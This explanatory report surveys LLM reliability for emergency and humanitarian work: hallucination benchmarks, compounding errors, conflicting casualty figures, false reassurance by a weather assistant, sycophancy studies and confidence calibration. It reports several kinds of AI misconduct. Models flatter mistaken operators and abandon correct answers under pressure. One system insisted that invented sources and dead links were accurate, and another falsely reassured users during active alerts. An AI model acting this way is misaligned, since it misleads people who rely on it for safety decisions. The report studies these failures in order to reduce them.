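Suppose a model gains one point for a correct statement, loses nine for a wrong one, and loses nothing for leaving a statement out. It should then include a statement only if it is at least 90% certain. If leaving it out loses five points, because someone may be trapped, 40% certainty is enough. Telling the model to omit anything uncertain would reduce inventions, but it would also leave out a woman who may be trapped on the stairs. It is better to include her and mark the report as unconfirmed.

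### Questions with a missing piece

Crisis messages often leave out something the reader needs, such as which bridge is shut. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how five models that anyone can download respond to missing information. They asked each model 142 factual questions, first in full and then with the main subject removed. For example, they asked for the tribe of the chief Geronimo, then for the tribe of "this chief".

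When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases. They answered the rest, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 27 of the 471 answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The wording was little help in spotting errors, since 75.3% of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think".

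The error rates are weak evidence about crisis software, because the models answered hard questions from memory with their reasoning turned down or off. The researchers also had to relabel 247 replies after finding that the raters had scored many requests for clarification as errors. The models' tendency to fill gaps without saying so is still a concern, particularly in automated systems, where a model that turns posts into map entries overnight has nobody to ask which bridge the writer meant.

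### What current hallucination rates measure

Published hallucination rates for current models range from a few per cent to well over half, largely because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

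The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. From these figures one can work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

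| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

On 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would give about 90 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 170 more wrong ones. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but a duty officer with no time to check would be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon.

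A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably attempted few questions. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% but is not among the top three net scores, which implies that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

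Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the progress. But newer models are not always more cautious. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate in May 2026, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions.

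Humanitarian staff often need facts that exist only in a local language. A test called ECLeKTic comes closer to this situation because its questions draw on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's own documentation, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions across 12 languages, the lowest share among the models compared.

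All of these tests measure recall, but a model that drafts a situation report works mostly from documents. The AI company Vectara tests how accurately models use a source by giving them an article to summarise and checking whether each summary is consistent with it. This check is difficult to automate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes limitations in existing detectors and proposes a method in which an LLM judges the summaries using human-annotated examples. Even a perfect check would not measure omissions, because a summary could pass with one accurate sentence about a minor detail.

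### How errors add up in a long report

A small error rate per claim becomes a large one per report. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a report with 40 claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An agency that produces ten such reports a day has a 98% chance of publishing at least one error on any given day. The error rate would have to fall to about one claim in 780 for a single report to have a 95% chance of being free of errors.

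Errors are often not independent. If a model assigns a message to the wrong town, every claim it derives from that message will be wrong too. Suppose the 40 claims come from eight messages, five from each, and the model misreads 1% of messages completely. The chance that the report contains an error falls to about 8%, but a report with any errors has at least five. The average number of errors per report is still 0.4.

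According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI found that about 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2, an older model, were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about seven claims per response. A situation report contains many more, so the 5.8% rate, which comes from ordinary conversations, probably understates how often one would contain a major error. An AI model with web access graded the responses, and it can make mistakes too.

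In another test, which covers legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. Agencies could judge situation reports the same way. A report should fail if it gives a wrong evacuation route, but not if it only misspells a minister's name.

The chance of an omission also grows with the number of losses an item lists. GPT-4 missed 16% of losses in the European Commission's laboratory. At that rate, if the misses are independent, a model would capture every loss in an item that lists five only 42% of the time (0.84⁵).

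### Summaries of reports that disagree

A situation report usually draws on many documents, which often conflict. Suppose the police count nine deaths at 8 a.m., a hospital counts 12 at noon, and the ministry announces 11 in the evening after finding that one person had been counted twice. An LLM that writes "12 people died" has omitted the correction. If it writes "about ten", it has invented a figure that appears in none of the sources. If it adds the three figures because they come from different institutions, it reports 32 deaths instead of 11.

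Choosing the most common figure doesn't solve the problem, because the earliest figure has had the longest time to spread. Fifteen articles may repeat the original count of nine deaths when only two carry the ministry's correction. Such repetition can mislead a model, as Metales and colleagues found with reworded copies of false claims.

Vectara's test cannot detect these mistakes because it compares a summary with a single article. A summary might be faithful to the police report and still be ten hours out of date. An agency can test how a system handles conflicting figures by giving it documents from a past disaster in which the figures changed, then checking whether the summary keeps the source and time of each figure. Such a summary would include both the police count of nine deaths by the morning and the ministry's latest figure of 11.

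### False reassurance during real weather alerts

A model can be dangerously wrong without inventing any details if it describes a hazardous situation as calm. Fadurudeen noticed this while testing Stormwise, a weather preparedness assistant he had built, during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. A version without access to official alerts stated that there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measures how often such false reassurance occurs.

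He recorded real alerts and weather conditions between 19 and 23 October 2026 and used them to build 117 replayable cases. An official alert was active in 69 cases, 32 were American locations without an alert, and 16 were places abroad that the weather service does not cover. He ran every case through five versions of the assistant, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The versions that were given alerts received only basic details such as the headline, severity and affected area. The table shows how often each version gave false reassurance during an alert, and how often it raised any alarm in the 32 American cases without one.

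| Version | Official alerts supplied? | False reassurance | Alarm in quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production system with its full instructions | Yes | 0 of 66 | 0% |
| Neutral instructions | Yes | 0 of 69 | 87.5% |
| Neutral instructions | No | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% |
| Neutral instructions, plus an order to disclose that it cannot see alerts | No | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% |
| The user's question alone | No | 0 of 69 | Not measured |

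The last row shows zero only because that version gave no advice. It replied to all 69 questions by asking what the user was preparing for. The 57 falsely reassuring replies implied that there was no alert by describing calm weather or telling the user that there was no immediate threat. Unlike the assistant's reply in Tucson, none explicitly denied that an alert existed.

Supplying the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this test, but telling the model to admit its blind spot did not help. Under that instruction, 12 of the 69 replies admitted it and 31 still reassured the user, up from 26 without the instruction. The increase may be due to chance (p = 0.40), so the test shows no benefit from the instruction and does not establish harm. Similar instructions have worked better for agents whose tools visibly fail. Fadurudeen has no firm explanation, but one difference is that his model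 received no error message, only ordinary current conditions, which can look calm for hours before a flood.

Even with access to alerts, the assistant was unreliable on quiet days. With neutral instructions, it raised an alarm in 28 of the 32 cases without an alert, though 27 of these alarms had the lowest severity, "minor". It raised alarms of "moderate" or higher severity in 3% of these cases, compared with 47% for each of the two versions that had neutral instructions but no access to alerts.

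Adding one sentence on how to respond when there are no alerts reduced false alarms from 28 to 10. But removing the same sentence from the production system's instructions produced only one false alarm, so something else in those instructions must have a similar effect, though Fadurudeen has not identified it.

He also found that the system could treat test alerts as real. The weather service regularly broadcasts tests, and an early version of his dataset contained ten tsunami cases that were all tests. He noticed only because the model had recognised one of them. He removed them from the study, but the production system still did not check whether an alert was marked as a test, so it could have warned a user about a tsunami that did not exist.

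The production system returned no answer in three of the 69 alert cases, so its result is out of 66. Fadurudeen's replays suggest that the missing answers exceeded a length limit. Complex situations need longer answers, so such a limit is most likely to block an answer when the user most needs one.

The study tested only one model in one system during one week in October, and none of the alerts had the highest severity. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the period, so the data probably omit many short-lived warnings, including those for tornadoes and flash floods. The production system gave no false reassurance in 66 replies, but its true rate could still be as high as 5.5%.

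Fadurudeen was also the only person who rated the replies, and he wrote the final categories after a first round of rating. In that round he marked six of the production system's 66 replies (9.1%) as false reassurance. Under the new categories the number fell to zero, because none of the six had denied the hazard. His reasoning is defensible, and he applied the categories to every version, but a second rater with no stake in the system might have classified the replies differently. Some of the 66 replies also had other faults: three played down the alert, four addressed the wrong hazard and one gave no real answer.

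Automatic scoring would have been worse than one biased rater. A program that searched the replies for telltale phrases found only four of the 57 cases of false reassurance. It also put the rate at 21.7% without the instruction to disclose the blind spot and 5.8% with it, so an agency relying on those figures would have concluded that the instruction had solved most of the problem.

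## When does a model agree with an operator who is wrong?

A model is most likely to agree with a mistaken operator when the question contains the operator's belief and the model cannot easily check it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models by having users insist on a wrong answer. The models gave in during about 1% of conversations about well-known facts and about 30% of those about hard puzzles. Many crisis questions, such as whether a levee will last the night, are more like the puzzles.

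### Errors that follow the user's belief

A sycophantic model fits its answer to what the user believes or wants, while a hallucination may have nothing to do with the user's beliefs. If an LLM invents a flooded school on Mill Street, a second query may produce a different school or none, and the mismatch is a warning. Repeating the question is less likely to expose a sycophantic error. An officer who asks "The levee is holding, isn't it?" and gets a wrong yes will probably get another by asking again in the same words, because the leading wording caused the error. A colleague who asks "The levee is failing, isn't it?" may also get a yes.

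Suppose that an officer gives a levee a 50% chance of holding and asks a model with access to gauge readings and field reports to confirm that it is. In this invented example, the model says yes 95% of the time when the levee is holding and 90% of the time when it is not. After a yes, the probability that the levee is holding is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The officer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that the officer asks "Is the levee holding or failing?" and that the model answers "holding" 90% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false. That answer raises the probability to

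0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 82%

The likelihood ratio is about 1.06 for a yes to the leading question and 4.5 for "holding" in reply to the neutral one, so 28 independent yeses would equal one "holding" as evidence. Answers to the same repeated question are not independent, so in practice even 28 would not be enough. A no to the leading question is more informative than a yes and lowers the probability to 33%, but "failing" in reply to the neutral question lowers it to 11%.

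### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the LLM to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement.

Early evidence fitted this account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues then found several forms of sycophancy in five AI assistants. Sharma's group also analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of answers and, according to *PARROT* (2025), estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. Cheng (2025) reports that people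 rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

A 6% advantage is small, but training a model to maximise its score can turn a slight preference into consistent behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this could happen, but acknowledges that the evidence from real models is mostly observational.

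Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, comes between pretraining and preference training. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. When users objected to correct answers, the versions with only pretraining gave in more often than the finished models.

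These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter model through its training and measured how much more often the model approved a choice when the user had already stated a preference for it. The effect was 19 points before preference training, which increased it to 42. Sycophancy can therefore enter at more than one stage of training, and a supplier that has improved its human feedback may not have removed it.

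A friendly manner can add to the problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief. The gap was slightly larger when users also expressed emotion. Callers in a disaster are often frightened and mistaken, so an agency that wants a comforting tone should test how that tone affects accuracy.

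### Correct answers abandoned after an objection

Older models readily changed their answers when questioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment on ten models and seven tasks in which the models reversed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested eight much more recent models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model first answered a question without knowing the user's view. The user then pressed for a particular answer three times, and the researchers recorded whether the model had adopted it by the end.

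| Type of question | Conversations in which the model adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 1.3% |
| Puzzle in which one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Puzzle in which the model must combine several clues | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

For puzzles that needed 12 or 16 clues to refute the user, the rate was 48%. Judging a levee can be similar, since an answer may depend on combining the river level, a seepage report, the age of the embankment and the forecast.

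Most models that gave in on hard puzzles did not know the answer. They adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could rarely solve, but in only 3.5% when they could reliably solve the puzzle. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) likewise attributes some agreement to a model's uncertainty. The harm to a dispatcher is the same whether or not the model knew the answer, but a model that gives in because it cannot check a claim needs better data or more time, which a reminder to be honest will not provide.

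On the puzzles, setting reasoning to its maximum cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 19.2% to zero and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 12.5% to zero. But some of Claude's replies exceeded a limit of 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and few dispatchers could wait for a reply that long.

Reasoning may also help less when the question does not contain the information needed to check the answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) used questions based on real online searches. With reasoning on, 56.1% of the answers Qwen was initially uncertain about changed to match the user's false belief, as did 39.8% of Doubao's. Both rates were higher than with reasoning off. However, Doubao with reasoning was also the only setting in which a user's false belief barely changed the overall share of correct answers.

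*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a challenge with no new information can lead a model to correct its own mistake if it has room to reason before answering. A dispatch system that accepts only "yes" or "no" leaves no room for that reasoning.

How the user argued made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than emotional appeals or bad arguments. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model conceding, it first conceded after the first push, so an agency can learn much about a model by objecting once to answers the agency knows are right.

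*BASIL* (2025) points out that changing an answer is rational when the user's statement contains valid evidence, so not every changed answer is an error of this kind. If an officer says "I'm standing on the levee and water is coming through," the model should change its answer.

### Leading questions and false premises

Models may be more easily misled when users state their view before the model answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 openly available models on 42,000 factual questions, adding a wrong answer in various wordings. Average accuracy fell the most, from 57% to 28%, with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which is how people in a control room naturally talk.

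Claiming expertise or telling the model that its answer would be evaluated made a difference of at most two percentage points compared with other wordings. Saying that the response was for a very important project did not help much either. An operator therefore should not expect to get a more independent answer by adding that lives are at stake.

These results look much worse than the 1.3% for well-known facts, but Seo and colleagues used harder trivia and many smaller models, and their models read the user's answer before giving their own. Nobody has isolated the effect of that last difference, but an operator can ask first and give their own view afterwards with no extra effort.

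Parikh tested how small changes in wording affect agreement by asking 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and allowing only yes or no answers. On average, the models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Ending the question with "right?" lowered this to 41%, while ending it with "maybe?" raised it to 68%. Part of that rise is reasonable, because it is easier to agree that a name might be better than that it is. But saying "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

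In most of the model families compared, newer models were less likely than older ones to agree because a question ended in "right?", but models that resisted this wording still followed a stated preference. A supplier could therefore show that its model withstands "The levee is sound, right?" without having tested "We're treating the levee as sound. Is it?" It is not known whether the same pattern holds for questions of fact.

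A false premise is harder to notice than a leading question because the user does not ask about it. In "Which road should we reopen first, now that the levee is holding?", the user asks only about the road. The web article *It agrees because you pushed back* summarises BrokenMath, a test from October 2025 in which researchers asked ten models to prove false mathematical statements. Even the best of them, GPT-5, attempted a proof 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, and mathematics differs from road closures, but a model can at least refute a false mathematical statement without outside information.

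A request for a number that nobody has also rests on a false premise. In the test by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never adopted the user's figure for an unmeasured quantity, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. If an official insists that about 40 people are trapped, one model's output could list that figure as a finding, while another's could list the number as unknown.

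A user's purpose alone can sometimes sway a model. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), prompts that made the user's goals clear but stated no belief shifted the models' analytical conclusions towards those goals. More capable models were more susceptible. Telling a model "I'm preparing the case for lifting the evacuation order" might therefore affect its summary of river data, even though the statement asserts nothing about the river.

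### Tests close to emergency work

No published experiment appears to test directly whether models give in to mistaken dispatchers, emergency managers or duty officers. The closest is a medical study, *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which an LLM played an emergency patient who demanded a CT scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advise against. Each of nineteen models played the doctor, with the guideline in its instructions, and the patient kept repeating the demand over ten exchanges.

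In October 2025, Peng and colleagues ran 1,425 simulated encounters and found that the share in which a model agreed to the request ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Seven models agreed less than 10% of the time and six agreed more than half the time. Neither size nor release date consistently predicted how often a model agreed. Two practising physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations, and their judgments matched the automatic scoring almost perfectly. Some of the models were already old when tested, so their individual rates are a poor guide to current products. But the wide variation between models is a good reason for an agency to test the exact model it intends to buy.

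The models agreed to 44% of requests for scans but only 27% of requests for opioids. Peng and colleagues suggest that the harm from a scan is less visible. If emergency operations are similar, the riskiest requests may be ones that look routine, such as moving a report down the queue. The person applying pressure in this experiment was a patient, so the closest match is probably a caller who keeps pressing an automated non-emergency line. A mistaken supervisor has more authority than a caller and may also control what data the model receives.

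Agencies that want a model small enough to run on a laptop should be especially careful. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions and found that, within the Qwen 3 family, smaller models were much more sycophantic than larger ones. It also found that raw sycophancy scores exaggerate the problem, because some small models change their answers erratically whatever the user believes.

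The evidence from intelligence work is mainly anecdotal. In *Why AI Agreeableness Poses Risks to OSINT Work*, a blog post from a company that trains analysts to use open sources, Jacob H (2025) describes showing Claude Sonnet 4 an aerial photograph with three circular structures. The model first identified them as missile launchers, but supported the analyst's reading after he suggested they were mortar positions. One conversation can't show how often this happens, and the analyst may have been right, but the model's second answer did little to confirm his reading.

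*The truth, according to you*, a column by a Florida fire division chief named Crouse, describes asking an AI system for public safety announcements. The system cited a "Federal Coastal Resilience Board", which does not exist, and supplied several dead links. When Crouse pressed it, it said the links were accurate, and it acknowledged the error only after a second prompt. Opening the links would have been a faster check than either prompt. Crouse calls the system's behavior sycophancy, but a model that simply followed a doubtful user would have backed down at once. His explanation fits better if he asked it to confirm that the links were good, but he does not quote his prompts, so the case is hard to classify.

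### The Hurricane Isaias graphic

The same uncertainty surrounds the wind graphic that a county emergency manager published during Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026 as a Category 3 storm. According to Grist, the graphic showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of extreme wind, might threaten the Alabama coast. A meteorologist saw that it was wrong and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. Myers said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

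This would be sycophancy if the manager wrote that a sting jet threatened his county and the chatbot went along with it despite having reason to doubt it. If he asked only for a map of the wind risk, the chatbot hallucinated the sting jet. Both could be true if the manager supplied the sting jet and the chatbot invented its location. An image generator may also just have followed an instruction, with no forecast data that could have given it reason to object. Grist published neither the prompt nor the conversation, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

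The manager could test whether his belief caused the error by repeating the request without mentioning a sting jet, and again with a statement that no unusual winds were expected. If the sting jet appeared in every response, his belief was not the cause. How to prevent the next error depends on the cause, because access to the official forecast might prevent a hallucination but would not necessarily stop a chatbot from exaggerating a danger that its user wanted to stress.

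### Rewording the question and hiding the operator's view

Neutral wording has the best experimental support among the simple remedies. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on 40 questions about debatable topics, and on versions of each question reworded as statements of varying certainty. The models were almost never sycophantic in response to questions. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for statements, and rose further as the user sounded more certain.

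The researchers then compared three remedies. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped somewhat, and having it rewrite the statement as a question before answering helped more. The best method used a second model to rewrite the statement, so the answering model saw only the question. On the scale of their statistical analysis, this reduced sycophancy more than two and a half times as much as the instruction did. People tend to look for support for what they already believe, so few operators will word every question neutrally during a flood. It therefore makes sense to let software do the rewording.

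None of the 40 questions had a clear right answer, however, so the experiment measured flattery and agreement, not factual errors. Hiding the operator's view can also make answers worse. In the test by Seo and colleagues, every model was most accurate when the user suggested the correct answer, and a filter that removes opinions would remove those suggestions too. An agency can limit this loss by giving the model observations, such as "The crew saw seepage at marker 12 at 14:10", and removing only conclusions, such as "so it's only minor".

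Another quick check is to ask the question both ways. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) cites a test of 14 models as judges in which positive and negative wordings of the same question produced inconsistent verdicts up to 66% of the time. If a model answers yes to both "Is the levee holding?" and "Is the levee failing?", the operator should ignore both answers. The operator should ask each version in a new conversation, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that earlier exchanges often make models more sycophantic.

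Crouse and Jacob H both recommend asking for the strongest opposing view. This can turn up a report that the operator had missed, but a model told to criticise will object to a sound levee almost as readily as to a failing one, so an objection alone proves little. The 95% and 90% rates have the same problem. The operator has to judge the evidence the model cites, such as a dated seepage report, and disregard how forcefully the model disagrees.

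### Needless contradiction

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a simple example of this fault, the opposite of sycophancy, in which the user correctly says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 5.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small models dropped a correct answer after an objection that gave no reason, and how often they kept a wrong answer after seeing real evidence against it. In a fact-checking test, training Llama 3.1 to resist objections reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's acceptance of good evidence by 53.7 points. Training on both skills together worked better, although in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset the two still did not improve together.

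Even before this training, the models accepted evidence less often, by 7 to 15 points, when the user presented the same text as a personal opinion. An operator with a seepage report should therefore paste in the report and name its source instead of writing "I think the levee is leaking".

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested a training method designed to avoid this trade-off. Users hesitantly suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong. Each trained model still rejected between 20% and 35% of these corrections.

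Suppose a model contradicts operators 90% of the time when they are wrong and 85% of the time when they are right. If half of their claims are wrong, a contradiction raises the probability that a claim is wrong only from 50% to 51%, so the model is as uninformative as one that nearly always agrees. An agency that tested it only with mistaken operators would score it at 90%.

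## Can a system's stated confidence be trusted?

An agency should not treat stated confidence as a probability until it has checked the figures against results on similar cases. The figures are often useful for ranking, because answers with higher scores tend to be right more often. But they are usually too high on hard questions, and they can become inaccurate when the event, the data or even the software's settings change. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems.

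### Measuring calibration

Suppose a system issues 200 alerts, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 140 prove true. If the system were well calibrated, about 180 would have proved true. It was right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score measures how far each stated probability was from what happened. If pᵢ is the probability given for item i, and yᵢ is 1 if the item proves true and 0 if it does not, the score for n items is

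Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. The 200 alerts score

(140 × 0.1² + 60 × 0.9²) / 200 = 0.25

If the system had given 70% each time, it would have scored

(140 × 0.3² + 60 × 0.7²) / 200 = 0.21

A figure of 50% for every alert also scores 0.25, so by this measure the 90% figures were no better than a coin toss.

Good calibration alone does not make confidence figures useful. If a system gives 70% for all 200 alerts and 140 are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a dispatcher choose between them. If it instead gives 95% to 100 alerts, of which 95 are true, and 45% to the other 100, of which 45 are true, it is still perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.15 and the dispatcher can start with the alerts that are more likely to be true. AUC measures this ability to sort separately from calibration, here as how often a correct answer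 has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

Many studies also report the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For the original 200 alerts, the error is 0.20.

All these measures need many cases. If an agency has only ten alerts at 90% confidence and seven prove true, the shortfall could be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

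### When a wrong probability changes the decision

Suppose that evacuating a street costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 20 if the street floods. If the probability of a flood is p, staying costs 20p on average, so evacuation pays when

p > 1 / 20 = 5%

If a system gives a probability of 2%, the expected loss from staying appears to be 0.4, and the officer leaves people in their homes. If the figure should have been 10%, the expected loss from staying is 2, twice that of evacuating, so the eight-point error has led to the wrong choice. The 20-point error in the earlier alerts would not have changed the decision, because 70% and 90% are both far above the 5% threshold. A system can therefore have a good average calibration score and still be inaccurate near the probability at which an agency's decision changes.

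A 2% chance of a flood is the same as 98% confidence that there will be none, so overconfidence in a reassuring answer understates the danger. Most tests of LLMs measure confidence in the answer the model prefers, and few show whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. An agency can check this in its own records, but it needs many of them. Out of 500 streets rated at 2%, about 10 should flood if the rating is accurate, compared with about 50 if the true chance is 10%.

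### Asking the model for a number

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask for one along with the answer. This works with any LLM, but the figure is generated text like the rest of the reply. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it.

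*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easier science and reading questions, because their confidence varied less than their accuracy. An agency that checks a system only on routine incidents could therefore conclude that the system is underconfident, then find it overconfident in an unusual incident.

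One of the six sets isolates the effect of difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average when the correct figure was about 10%. Over all four margins, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, close to their average score of 54.2%. The other six had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

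In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time will score 0.1875 on the Brier measure, where lower is better. The models' scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and five models did worse than guessing this way. Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time. Had it stated 55% confidence for every answer, it would have scored about 0.25, better than it did with its own confidence figures.

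A quarter of the questions asked for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models mostly gave 25% confidence on these, but the instructions had told them that 25 means a random guess. The result is encouraging for crisis work, where an operator may ask about a street on which the model has no data, though an operator's open question would not include that instruction.

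The mathematical problems in the study by Khaitan and colleagues are far harder than these questions. The model chose problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% chance. Its ratings were still useful for ranking the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

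Selection probably explains part of the overconfidence. If a model's estimates are partly noise, picking the problems with the highest estimates also picks many overestimates. Alert software selects in a similar way when it shows a dispatcher only the highest-scoring items.

Small models' stated confidence may not even be useful for ranking their answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

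### Probabilities inside the model

An LLM gives each token it writes a probability, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × …

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the answer's length and wording. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 60% and one of 30 tokens has 21%, although the longer answer may be just as likely to be true. Wording matters because a model might give 45% to "The bridge is shut" and 45% to "The bridge is closed". Software that checks only one of these sentences would report 45%, although their shared meaning has a probability of 90%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, warns that token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. The problem largely disappears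 when the answer is one label from a short list, so internal probabilities are better suited to sorting posts than to judging a written report.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training a model on human preferences may make its output probabilities less well calibrated, in which case asking the model to state its confidence as a number can work better. Suppliers of commercial models also often do not release these probabilities.

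Turning a model's reasoning mode on or off can reverse the relationship between its internal probabilities and its accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. An agency that set up a probability filter in one mode and then switched to the other could discard the better answers.

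### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers match. If a model is guessing, its answers should vary. But an error from the training data or a leading question will tend to appear every time.

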